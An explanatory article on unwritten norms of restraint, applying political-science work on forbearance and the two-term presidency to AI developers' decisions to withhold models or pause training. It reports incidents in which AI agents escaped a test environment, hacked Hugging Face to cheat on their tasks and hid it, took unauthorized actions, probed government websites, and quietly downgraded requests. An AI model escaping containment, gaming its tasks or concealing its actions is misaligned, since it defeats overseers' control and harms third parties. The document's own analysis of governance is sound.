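# Unwritten norms of restraint among AI developers and states, and how they break down

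## What restraint norms are and who is in a position to hold back

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that actors will not do something they are able and legally free to do. In artificial intelligence, the actors are mainly frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, and the governments that regulate those companies and buy from them. A company may withhold a strong model from the public after finishing it, or wait before training the next one. A government may keep AI out of some of its weapons even though no treaty requires it to. Such restraint rests on custom, good faith and the belief that rivals will behave the same way.

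Political scientists studied this kind of restraint long before AI companies existed, mostly in legislatures and presidencies, where office-holders have many lawful powers they seldom use. Much of the vocabulary comes from their work, though not all of it fits AI equally well.

### Norms and informal institutions

Researchers define norms by what people expect, what they value or what they do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod preferred to define them by behavior. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), he held that a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish those who do not. Under this definition, a norm can be weak or strong and can fade by degrees. The punishment can be disapproval or retaliation in kind, and need not come from a court.

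On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people follow a norm when they prefer to conform if others do and expect that others will. Someone who loses that expectation may stop complying even if they still think the norm is a good one.

An informal institution is a rule of this sort that has become established in politics. *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (Helmke and Levitsky 2003, a working paper that became a journal article in 2004) defines informal institutions as shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create, communicate and enforce "outside of officially sanctioned channels". Formal institutions are openly codified, such as constitutions, statutes and the official rules of a party or a church.

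A norm exists only where others would object to a breach, so regular behavior alone does not qualify. Helmke and Levitsky illustrate this with an example from the political scientist Daniel Brinks. People take off their coats in restaurants and their hats in church, but only removing the hat follows a rule, since nobody minds if a diner keeps a coat on. By the same test, an AI company follows a norm if it could sell a model at a profit but delays it because its staff, its peers or officials would object. It does not follow one if it delays because it lacks the chips to serve customers. The two delays may look identical from outside, and a company short of chips has good reason to describe its delay as restraint.

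Helmke and Levitsky would identify an unwritten norm by establishing what the actors expect of one another, which community the rule covers and how its members enforce it. For AI, the community is hard to establish because a norm that binds a few laboratories in California may have no influence on a developer in Hangzhou.

Helmke and Levitsky also distinguish informal rules that fill gaps in working laws from those that replace laws that have failed. In Mexico in the 1990s, government and opposition leaders settled disputed elections by gentlemen's agreement because the electoral courts lacked credibility, and the practice faded as the courts gained it. Where legislation is thin, AI companies' voluntary safety promises look like substitutes for law. Such substitutes can also obstruct the law, because they give some people a stake in keeping things informal. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future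 of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, accuses the companies of something close to this in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He says they stalled regulation for years, and that the race between them might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Nobody can test whether the race would have gone differently, though the mechanism he describes is familiar.

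### The two-term presidency: custom, breach and law

The limit on how long an American president may serve began as a custom, was broken, and later became law. Azari and Smith (2012), in *Unwritten Rules*, treat the custom as an informal institution that completed the formal ones. It filled a gap in the Constitution, which originally set a four-year term but did not limit re-election.

George Washington retired in 1797 after two terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Terms and Tenure* (2019), he cited weariness and age and gave no sign that he meant to bind anyone else. Thomas Jefferson deliberately turned that retirement into a rule. In 1805 he wrote that after a few more precedents "the obstacle of habit" would stand in the way of any president who tried to stay longer. When the Vermont legislature later asked him to run for a third term, he refused to set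 the first example. Madison, Monroe and Jackson also retired after two terms, though they could probably have won a third.

The two-term custom then held until 1940, but most presidents of the period never got near the limit, because they died, lost or failed to win renomination. Between Jackson, who left office in 1837, and Woodrow Wilson, who entered it in 1913, only Ulysses Grant served two full terms in a row. By the hat-and-coat test, the only evidence of restraint comes from the few occasions when somebody wanted a third term and might have got it.

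Ulysses Grant and Theodore Roosevelt were both in a position to break the two-term custom for American presidents. Republican leaders floated a third term for Grant in 1876 but dropped the idea after a public outcry. In 1880 Grant led the first ballot at the party's convention without a majority, and James Garfield won the nomination on the thirty-sixth. On the night of the 1904 election, Roosevelt promised not to run again, adding that the two-term custom "regards the substance and not the form". By 1912 Roosevelt wanted to return to office and said the promise had only ruled out a third *consecutive* term. The Republicans nominated someone else, so Roosevelt ran for a new party, which split the vote and gave Woodrow Wilson the presidency.

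Goldstein and Schumock (2024), in *The Weight of Precedent*, call attempts like these transgressions and reserve the word violation for an attempt that succeeds and takes the norm down with it. In their account the president's own party does the punishing, since it can refuse to nominate its leader or to campaign for one. They model the party's choice as a trade between a single gain now and a stream of smaller gains later. If the rival party will respect the norm, a party punishes a transgression when

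p · δ^τ · (x − 1) / (1 − δ) ≥ β

β is the party's one-time gain from breaking the norm. Cooperation between the party and the president is worth x in each period in office while the norm survives, and 1 once it has gone. The chance of holding office in any later period is p, the punishment lasts τ periods, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the party cares about the future. One of Goldstein and Schumock's illustrations uses x = 1.5, p = 0.75, τ = 3 and β = 1.2. With these values, the left-hand side is about 2.7 for a patient party (δ = 0.9), which punishes the president. It is about 0.4 for a less patient party (δ = 0.7), which lets the president break the norm. The condition is harder to meet if the party expects its opponents to break the norm as soon as they take office.

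In 1940 the Democrats let Franklin Roosevelt run for a third term. Germany had overrun much of western Europe, the economy had not fully recovered from the Depression, and the party wanted Roosevelt's experience and programs as much as he wanted the job. In the model's terms, β had risen for both party and president, and Goldstein and Schumock find that a norm is most at risk when both stand to gain from ending it. They add that the Republicans, who had blocked third terms for Grant and Theodore Roosevelt, came from a tradition more suspicious of long presidencies. This explanation was fitted to a handful of cases after the event, but it agrees with how the breach looked at the time. Roosevelt broke no law, acted openly, and had an emergency as his reason. The Republican candidate, Wendell Willkie, made the two-term custom a centerpiece of his campaign and lost.

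Once the other party controlled Congress, it moved to codify the norm. Republicans won both houses in 1946, and within three months of taking their seats they had sent the states a constitutional amendment. It passed the House by 285 to 121 and the Senate by 59 to 23. Every Republican who voted supported it, and a bloc of mostly southern Democrats supplied the rest of the two-thirds majority. Opponents called it revenge on a dead man. The states completed ratification in February 1951.

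The written rule is firmer than the custom but in one respect narrower, because it bars anyone only from being *elected* president more than twice. Congress considered and passed over a broader text, under which a two-term president could not "be chosen or serve" again. GPO's *Twenty-Second Amendment* (2022), from the official annotated Constitution, therefore leaves open whether a two-term president could return through the vice presidency. Lawyers can argue about the form of the amendment's rule, whereas Theodore Roosevelt's custom looked to the substance.

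### Why research on backsliding turned to unwritten rules

Backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic rules and norms by people who hold office under them. The study of backsliding grew out of a change in how democracies are harmed. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, observed that open coups and blatant election-day fraud had declined since the Cold War, while leaders more often enlarged their own powers and tilted elections by subtler means, using legitimate institutions as cover. Scholars still dispute how far democracy as a whole has receded. Kaufman (2025) notes that some doubt there has been a general recession at all, though step-by-step erosion is plain in at least some countries.

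Term limits show why a written constitution is a poor guide to this process. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied leaders around the world who had reached their term limits. At least a third tried to stay in office, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. None simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds of the attempts used constitutional amendments, and the rest used other legal routes. If leaders keep to the letter of the law, a researcher who checks only for illegality will miss most of the damage.

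In the United States, attention turned to broken norms with the 2016 election. Chafetz and Pozen (2018) describe a sudden surge of writing about them, but caution that such complaints are much older than Donald Trump's presidency. Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, who had worked on failing democracies abroad, told the Harvard Gazette in January 2018 (*The big squeeze on American democracy*) that Trump's campaign threats against rivals had persuaded them to study their own country. One of the norms they thought was in danger was forbearance, or restraint in using one's lawful powers.

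The parallel with AI is limited because frontier developers hold no public office and AI development never had a settled constitution to slide back from. The method of identifying lawful acts that people used to avoid is easier to apply to AI than the diagnosis.

### Why anyone asks developers to hold back

Three dangers come up repeatedly. The first is misuse. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get help from its Claude models with research that could aid in building biological weapons. The second is loss of control. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their tasks, and they concealed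 it. The third is that AI speeds up AI research. Models that build their own successors would leave people less time to find out what each generation can do before the next arrives. This prospect led the heads of the leading US companies to call for a slowdown in September 2026. In each case, the company would profit from going ahead, but much of the harm would fall on others.

### The actors and their choices

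As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and Elon Musk's xAI is the other American company in the top group. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind. That gap roughly limits how long an American developer can hold back on its own, because it loses its lead if it waits longer than that while its Chinese rivals carry on.

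The US and Chinese governments each have authority over their own developers, and each has armed forces that want what those developers make. The European Union has no developer in the top group, but it has a large market and a binding law, the AI Act.

| Actor | What it could do | What it might refrain from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US developers | Release every model once it is ready and start training the next | Releasing the strongest models, training at full speed, selling for some military uses |
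| Chinese developers | Publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which nobody can then recall | Publishing the weights of models with dangerous skills |
| US government | Use AI in war and surveillance as far as the law allows; penalize suppliers that set conditions | Handing certain decisions to machines; reprisals against a supplier that says no |
| Chinese government | Steer money and chips to its developers; put their models to military use | Racing to close the gap; automating some military decisions |
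| EU and its member states | Loosen the AI Act to attract developers; field military AI, which the Act does not cover | Competing by weakening safeguards; fielding some weapons |
| Outside evaluators | Publish critical findings; end their work with a company | Disclosing details that would help attackers |
| Employees | Resign, speak publicly, move to a rival | Working on projects they think reckless |
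| Investors | Press for faster releases; sell out of a company that waits | Punishing delay |

Developers and governments are the ones in a position to hold back. Evaluators, employees and investors matter mostly for how they respond when someone else breaks or keeps a norm. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits, wrote the public post-mortem of the Hugging Face incident. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, helped set off the September debate by warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nonprofits and former employees like these can't stop a release, but they can make it embarrassing for the developer.

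Investors give AI companies a reason not to hold back. Martin reports that AI stocks fell when the heads of the companies called for a slowdown, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. The two-term custom had an enforcer in the president's party, which outlived any one president and sometimes preferred the custom to the candidate. An AI company's closest equivalents are its board and shareholders, but they share in the gains from going ahead, much as the Democratic Party stood to gain from Franklin Roosevelt's run for a third term in 1940.

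Governments can also punish restraint. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reported that the Defense Department then cut its use of the models and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

Informal rules that nobody enforces have no natural lifespan. Helmke and Levitsky contrast kinship customs, which faded slowly, with the binding of girls' feet in China, which had lasted for centuries but disappeared within a single generation once enough families believed that others would give it up too. The two-term custom lasted 144 years, but only a few presidents in that time were ever in a position to break it. A frontier developer has to decide whether to hold back with every new model, which now means every few months.

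## Forbearance, or declining to use a power one has

The best-known account of why office-holders leave lawful powers unused, in the study of democratic backsliding, is Levitsky and Ziblatt's *How Democracies Die* (2018). The book defines forbearance as avoiding acts that keep to the letter of the law but "obviously violate its spirit".

In American Educator's *The Crisis of American Democracy* (2020), Levitsky and Ziblatt describe forbearance as underusing the powers one has, and they list several such powers. An American president can pardon almost anyone. If the president's party controls Congress, it can enlarge the Supreme Court and fill the new seats with allies. Congress can shut down the government by refusing to fund it. Ziblatt gave another example, impeachment, in an interview with Andy Fitch. The House of Representatives can impeach a president by simple majority, so the opposing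 party could do it whenever it controls the House, but before 1998 the House had gone 130 years without impeaching a president.

Levitsky and Ziblatt explain this restraint by comparing democracy to a game that the players want to keep playing. If a party cripples or enrages its opponents, they may refuse to play the next round. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Ziblatt said that any organization needs self-imposed limits on power, which gives some reason to try applying the idea to companies.

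Rozenshtein (2018), in *A Whimper, Not a Bang*, a mostly admiring review of the book, pointed out that Levitsky and Ziblatt do not explain how norms arise, which makes their advice to rebuild them hard to act on. He also pointed out that they give no way to tell a justified breach from an unjustified one. Before the Civil War, abolitionists broke the most serious norms, because the Constitution itself protected slavery. Ziblatt conceded to Fitch that norms are not neutral and that democratization often means demolishing some of them. The New Republic observed that he and Levitsky largely turned from norms to the design of the Constitution in a later book, *Tyranny of the Minority*.

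### Ingham's case against "letter and spirit"

The political scientist Sean Ingham objects to the definition itself. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, wants to know whether forbearance helps to keep a democracy stable. He calls the claim that it does the forbearance conjecture, and he sets three criteria for any definition of the term:

- **Explanatory power:** the conjecture must be capable of being false.
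- **Broad scope:** it must apply to many democracies, including well-designed ones.
- **Theoretical grounding:** there must be some reason to expect the acts in question to do harm.

Ingham uses Weimar Germany to show how a definition of forbearance can fail. The Weimar constitution let the president give the chancellor power to rule by decree in vaguely defined emergencies. If forbearance is defined as not using powers that would end democracy, the conjecture would mean only that a democracy lasts until somebody ends it, which is true but explains nothing. It would also cover only countries whose constitutions contain such a power.

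Levitsky and Ziblatt's definition does better on scope, since every constitution leaves room for acts that respect its words but defeat its purpose. However, it fails on theoretical grounding. Ingham imagines the US Senate voting unanimously to abolish the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote. The senators would be following the letter of the Constitution but arguably violating its spirit, because the Senate exists partly to check simple majorities. Yet if every senator agrees, there is no reason to think that democracy has become less stable.

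Levitsky and Ziblatt also often describe forbearance as respect for informal norms, and Ingham thinks this description explains less. The British Crown may formally choose anyone as prime minister, but by custom it picks a member of Parliament who commands a majority in the House of Commons. If the Crown dropped that custom and nobody objected, Britain would no longer be a democracy. The breach would itself be the end of democracy rather than its cause, just as a divorce is the end of a marriage. Ingham also treats following the applicable rules, written or unwritten, as part of what democracy is. On that assumption, any breach of an informal rule that governs an official's powers is already backsliding, so it can't explain why backsliding begins.

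One could reply that breaches cause further breaches. Ingham grants this, but says it explains only why erosion continues once it starts. He also accepts the older definition as a way to diagnose decline.

### Acts of uncertain legitimacy

Ingham proposes that officials forbear when they refrain from acts that are within democracy's rules but are not commonly known to be. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No large population meets that standard, so Ingham requires only that almost everyone aware of the act be confident that it is legitimate, be confident that almost everyone else is too, and so on. Citizens need not know any constitutional law, because they can reasonably infer that an act was within the rules if the politicians who would normally object stay quiet. On this definition, the Senate did not forbear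 when it refused to consider Merrick Garland for the Supreme Court in 2016. Even if the refusal broke no rule, so many people thought it did that its legitimacy was not common knowledge.

The harm comes through a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Ingham starts from an existing theory that governments that control the police and the army still leave office when they lose because they expect mass resistance if they refuse. But few people want to protest alone, so each joins only if enough others seem likely to. Whether a crowd turns up therefore depends on whether people expect one, and even people who all want to defend democracy will stay at home if none of them does.

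An ambiguous act can disturb this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in a group of 100 citizens, resistance succeeds if 60 take part, and that 70 would join if they expected it to succeed. A president who cancelled an election would face all 70. But suppose the president first does something lawful but doubtful, which 40 of the 70 accept as legitimate and the other 30 protest as a breach. The protesters, who had counted on those 40, can't tell whether they sincerely read the rules differently or simply favor the president. If the protesters stop counting on just 11 of them, they expect only 59 people to resist, which is too few to succeed. The 40 can make the same mistake about the 30, whom they saw resisting a lawful decision. When the president later cancels an election, none of the 70 resists, even though all of them may still be willing to.

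Ingham calls this the seeds-of-doubt mechanism. Ambiguous acts could breed mistrust even among citizens who were all sincerely committed to democracy, unless they also knew this about one another. Even a selfish politician may avoid such acts, because fair elections are the safest way back to power after a defeat. An aspiring autocrat has the opposite incentive, and may seek out ambiguous acts to divide the people who would resist a real attack on democracy.

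Ingham argues for his theory but offers no data. He suggests survey experiments to test whether seeing others accept an abuse makes people doubt that those others would resist the next one. He assumes that people are more willing to protest when they expect more others to join them, but notes that this may not hold everywhere. His claim covers only effects on mutual trust, so a questionable maneuver to end the filibuster could damage that trust and still strengthen democracy overall if it relieved enough gridlock.

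### The Democrat's Dilemma

Sometimes a supporter of democracy has good reason not to forbear. Ingham's main example is a prosecutor with evidence that a candidate tried to intimidate an election official. The rule of law would normally require charges, and dropping the matter could encourage the next candidate to try the same thing. But in a polarized country, many citizens will not trust the evidence. They will see a government jailing its opponent and conclude that everyone who approves has stopped caring about the rules. Ingham calls this the Democrat's Dilemma, where "democrat" means a supporter of democracy from any party.

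In a severe form of the dilemma, half the public thinks the law requires charges and the other half thinks it forbids them. The prosecutor then has no uncontroversial option, so forbearance is impossible. Ingham points out that with good enough estimates of each effect, the choice would be an ordinary calculation, and the answer might well be to prosecute. Prosecutors don't have those estimates. The theory gives them a reason to hold back, but it does not determine whether that reason outweighs the others.

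### A four-part test for AI

In AI, an actor forbears when it could do something, the law allows it, the actor gives something up by holding back, and others expect it to hold back. Restraint that doesn't meet all four conditions is not forbearance.

| What the company does | Could it do otherwise? | Would that be lawful? | Does holding back cost it anything? | Do others expect it? | What to call it |
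|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety report that a statute requires | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Legal compliance |
| Delays a model because it lacks the chips to run it | No | Yes | No, as there was no launch to give up | Perhaps | Incapacity |
| Delays a model that makes too many errors to sell | Yes | Yes | No, as an early launch would lose customers | Perhaps | Ordinary product caution |
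| Announces that it is withholding a model it never planned to sell | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | Publicity |
| Withholds a finished, profitable model that peers and staff think too dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbearance |

Forbearance becomes compliance when a legislature requires what developers had been doing voluntarily. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law then required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

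These laws still leave much uncovered. SB 53 sets no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back, and it encourages fuller disclosure without requiring it. The law did not cover the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's agents, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had earlier opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). If California agrees, the law will require more of the restraint that is now voluntary.

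In politics too, parties that lack the power to act can seem to be holding back on principle. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, also on openparliament.ca, the political scientist Cas Mudde argued that parties often held back because they lacked full power. He contrasted Hungary with Austria, where right-wing populists had to share office with another party that kept them in check. Similarly, an AI developer some months behind the leaders has never had one of the strongest models to withhold, so its record is little evidence of what it would do with one.

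What an actor gives up by holding back has to be measured before counting other people's reactions. Suppose a company keeps a model off the market only because its staff would resign if it were released. Once the resignations are counted, the delay leaves the company no worse off. But the threat of resignation is how the norm works, so a test that excluded such cases would exclude most enforced norms. Like Ingham's theory, the test does not depend on motive. A company that would delay an unready product even if nobody else cared is not showing forbearance, because it is only looking after its product.

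Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because a company can give up real revenue and also boast about it. In China, some of the public regard warnings about models too strong to release as self-flattering marketing, according to *AI模型强到厂商不敢发布AI巨头内部安全争议升温* (2026), a report on the news portal Sina (新浪网). The suspicion is reasonable when the only evidence is the company's own announcement. Accounts from staff are better evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Their fears do not prove that either company is giving anything up. To establish that, an outsider would need to know whether the model was finished and what it would have earned.

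The hardest part of establishing that a norm of forbearance exists is showing that people expect the restraint. A company that delays a model when nobody expected it to may be behaving well, but it is not yet following a norm. The same was true of George Washington when he retired after two terms.

### A hypothetical preview

Suppose a large developer finishes a model much stronger than its last one and opens it to 2,000 paying business customers. It calls the launch a "preview", asks for feedback, and publishes none of the usual safety findings.

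Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. But the statute's definition of "deploy" excludes access that a third party receives mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The company's lawyers argue that customers who send feedback are evaluating it. A critic can answer that the customers are paying to use it in their daily work. We will assume that a court would eventually side with the company, so that the launch is lawful, as Ingham's definition requires, although nobody can be sure of that on the day of the launch.

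The customers disagree about the missing report. A software firm that wants early access regards its absence as normal for a test product. A hospital whose risk committee was waiting for the report turns down the preview and suspects the software firm of not caring about safety. Inside the AI company, the engineers who ran the tests saw reassuring results and consider the report paperwork. Some of their colleagues believe managers chose the word "preview" to avoid writing the report.

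Officials are divided too. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a company at the law's revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. One lawyer in the office wants to sue, and another would rather wait for a clearer case. The state's Office of Emergency Services may hold a confidential summary of the risks from the company's internal use of its models. If officials stay quiet because that summary reassured them, outsiders can't tell whether they were reassured or indifferent. Some will take the silence as a sign that the launch was proper, just as citizens do when no politician objects.

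Six months later, a rival puts an even stronger model on general sale without publishing a report or calling the release a preview. This plainly breaches the norm. The hospital would suspend its contract if other big customers did the same, but it remembers that the software firm bought the preview. An engineer would sign a protest letter, but remembers how many people in the field were indifferent last time. The attorney general's staff recall that few people complained, and doubt they would have much support for a long lawsuit. Most of these people disapprove, and each of them would act if others did too. The rival hears scattered objections and keeps selling the model.

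The first company could have avoided all this by publishing the summary anyway. SB 53 lets developers put it in a system card, the report on tests and risks that usually comes with a new model, so the only significant drawback would have been any embarrassment or delay the findings caused. Once the preview was out, the attorney general faced a version of the Democrat's Dilemma. A lawsuit would have looked like harassment to everyone who thought the launch was lawful, but doing nothing would have encouraged other developers to withhold their summaries too.

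The outcome is not inevitable, because an ambiguous case can also push a state to clarify the law, for example by officially stating that paying customers count as users. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) finds that California still has basic choices to make about how to apply the law, including which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. A clear ruling would settle how the law treats the next preview, but it would do less to change the hospital's opinion of the software firm.

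### Where the comparison with democracy fails

Ingham's theory assumes that citizens broadly share a set of rules and disagree about whether a particular act complies with them. AI has no such agreed constitution. SB 53 supplies some rules for one state, but as Ziosi and colleagues explain, the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices. A developer that publishes the weights of a strong model may think this is ordinary good practice while a rival thinks it reckless, in which case they disagree about the rule itself. The rival would be wrong to treat the release as evidence of bad faith, and the two were probably never in the same coordination game.

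Rozenshtein's question about justified breaches also becomes more pressing without a constitution. Levitsky and Ziblatt could say that forbearance protects democracy, which most of their readers value. A norm of withholding strong models protects the public from some dangers, but it also leaves those models in the hands of a few companies. Someone who fears that concentration more than misuse has a reason to break the norm, and the two sides have no shared founding document they can use to settle the disagreement.

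No electorate can remove a developer, either. In Ingham's account, elections give the public a regular chance to dismiss a party, and they give the losers a reason to keep to the rules, since they may win next time. Customers can leave an AI company, but many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not its customers. A company that falls behind also has no fixed date for another chance. If it thinks the current lead will decide everything, it has little reason to hold back for the sake of future rounds.

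Forbearance is also less necessary in AI than in politics because developers are subject to a government. In Ingham's theory, citizens must resist in large numbers because the officials they oppose already control the police and the army. Against a developer, one determined attorney general with an adequate statute can be enough, provided that the government wants to act. Governments that are holding back their own power, for instance over military uses of AI, are much closer to the officials Ingham had in mind.

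The theory also requires watchers who can see a breach and act on it. Anyone can see that a president has cancelled an election, but few outsiders can see a training run or a model that a company uses only internally. Employees can, and the company depends on their work. In Ingham's theory the watchers may be an elite instead of the whole public, and employees are probably the group that fits best. Like his citizens, they are reluctant to act alone, and their salaries and shares depend on the company they would be resisting. But a few hundred engineers can ask one another whether they would resign, which is much easier than finding out what millions of voters would do.

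## Holding back models and slowing training

In February 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no products to sell, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of English. It withheld the full version, saying people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI said, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

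Other people could build GPT-2 too. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing and published it in August 2019. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced another copy in June but then decided not to publish it. He argued that AI researchers needed to get into the habit of holding back before somebody built a truly dangerous model.

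Leahy did better on the four-part test than OpenAI. OpenAI could lawfully have published the model, but it gave up little by waiting, and most researchers expected it to publish, as was customary in their field. With its staged release, OpenAI tried to start a norm, much as Jefferson did by refusing to run for a third term. Since the danger never appeared, later skeptics could also cite the episode. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls GPT-2 "quaint, not dangerous" while questioning newer warnings from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

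### Chatbots that stayed inside

Google had its own chatbots years before ChatGPT. It described one, Meena, in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but kept both from the public, citing safety and bias. Two of the engineers behind them, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted a release and left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google's managers told staff that Google had more reputation to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a startup did. Google announced a competitor, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

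Google was able to release a chatbot and legally allowed to, and it lost its head start by waiting. In 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer back. It is less clear that anyone outside the company expected it to wait, and the managers' worry about reputation looks mostly like ordinary product caution.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by mid-2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude that month, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. Many of its founders, staff and backers feared a race and would probably have objected to an early launch, so the delay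 counts as forbearance, at least within a small community. Like Google's, it ended largely because waiting no longer protected much once ChatGPT was out.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some people close to Anthropic took the 2022 decision to be a standing policy. They objected in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many published tests. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given him the impression that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote on the forum LessWrong that a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 had left the same impression. Branwen understood the policy to be that Anthropic would build leading models for its own research, sell only second-best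 ones, and let others move first.

Anthropic never published such a promise. In its 2023 statement, it said only that it did not wish to speed up capabilities and aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating them. These two accounts describe a private statement of intent that listeners remembered in similar terms and relied on.

That can be enough for a norm, but nobody had settled what "the frontier" meant. Claude 3 came out a year after GPT-4, and OpenAI presumably had stronger models in-house, so a defender could argue that Anthropic had not pushed the frontier. Some people saw a broken promise and others saw an ordinary product launch, the kind of split Ingham expects from ambiguous acts.

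In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now argues openly that a careful company should lead, because it can then do more to move its rivals toward better practices. He concedes that leading also accelerates the field.

### Limited releases in 2026

By 2026, the dangers were much easier to demonstrate. In April, Anthropic revealed a model called Mythos but kept it and similar models from the public, partly because it was so good at getting around cybersecurity defenses. The restriction lasted until June, when the company released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model more capable than any it had sold before (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic now limited some of what the model could do instead of withholding it entirely. Fable 5 quietly downgraded certain requests, though Anthropic changed course on this after criticism.

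Google also limited access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which was available only to selected users when it took first place in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, in October 2026. Limited access alone is weak evidence of a safety motive, because companies also limit access to test products and ration chips.

The Chinese developer Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so it can't restrict access afterward and must decide beforehand what to leave out. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. The removal has no end date, but anyone who downloads the weights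 can try to restore the missing skills through training.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face hack

The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shifted attention from releasing models to training them. The agents escaped during an internal test, so withholding the models from the public would not have prevented the hack. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in afterward, judged that the agents were trying to get a higher score rather than carrying out a longer-term scheme.

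OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described these steps on August 18, the two-week pause had ended but the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI acted partly because of the hack and partly because it had concluded on August 7 that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills in the company's safety framework.

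OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Its new monitoring system uses extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not plan to bill customers for this. OpenAI resumed each job once it met the new security rules, giving priority to safety research, and has since released Astra.

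At the time, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported. But two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, after its agents had also taken unauthorized actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of the training had resumed by then. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features. The public learned of the pause only afterward, and a pause can't change what rivals expect of each other if they don't know about it.

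OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, traced the decision to a research model that had gained limited internet access. Outsiders learned of the pause several days after it began, just after the company had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to "hit pause" again in future. It later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company now runs frontier training without live internet access.

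Some of this was repair work that OpenAI was not entirely free to skip, because a company that knowingly let its agents keep breaking into other people's computers would risk lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. But OpenAI could probably have fixed its test environments and started its largest training run at the same time, so holding back that run looks more like voluntary restraint.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer pauses as a first step. He told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

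### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

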